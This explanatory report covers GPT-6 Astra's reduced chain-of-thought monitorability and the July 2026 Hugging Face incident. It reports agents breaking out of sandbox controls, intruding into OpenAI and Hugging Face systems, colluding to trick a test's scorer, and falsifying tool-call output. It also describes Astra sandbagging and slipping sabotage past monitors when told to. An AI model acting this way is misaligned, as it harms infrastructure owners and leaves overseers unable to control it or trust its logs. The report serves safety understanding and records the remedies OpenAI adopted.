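Monitors of this kind work better if the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it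 hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which describes the change in monitorability as a "substantial decrease".

These findings mainly show what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it tends to do. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it keeps more closely to what people intend. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there.

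OpenAI has added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. OpenAI says the monitoring runs asynchronously and raises alerts, so unlike an approval prompt, it doesn't hold up each call for someone to check.

Critics worry more about later models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network several times, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

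### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found when they investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared information, and 700 of them joined the attack. The reason for attacking that they gave most often in their chains of thought was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

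OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) finds causes in both the models and their surroundings. The models cheated, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

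Training had probably strengthened some of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly probed their environment when their tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward afterwards. An outcome reward can reinforce a forbidden shortcut, just as it can reinforce a needless search.

The sandbox relied on software with flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI ran the test without its usual product safeguards or its chain-of-thought monitors. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how far it went.

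OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test. With ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, whereas the harness often makes little difference to coding scores. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests after the event, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

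CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's technical report calls the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The evidence supports blaming both, since a stronger sandbox might have contained the same models, and some agents with the same opportunity refused to take part. The incident also shows that operators can't assume their logs are accurate. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had deliberately falsified the output of a tool call, though the cases they saw were simple trials that were easy to spot.

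OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
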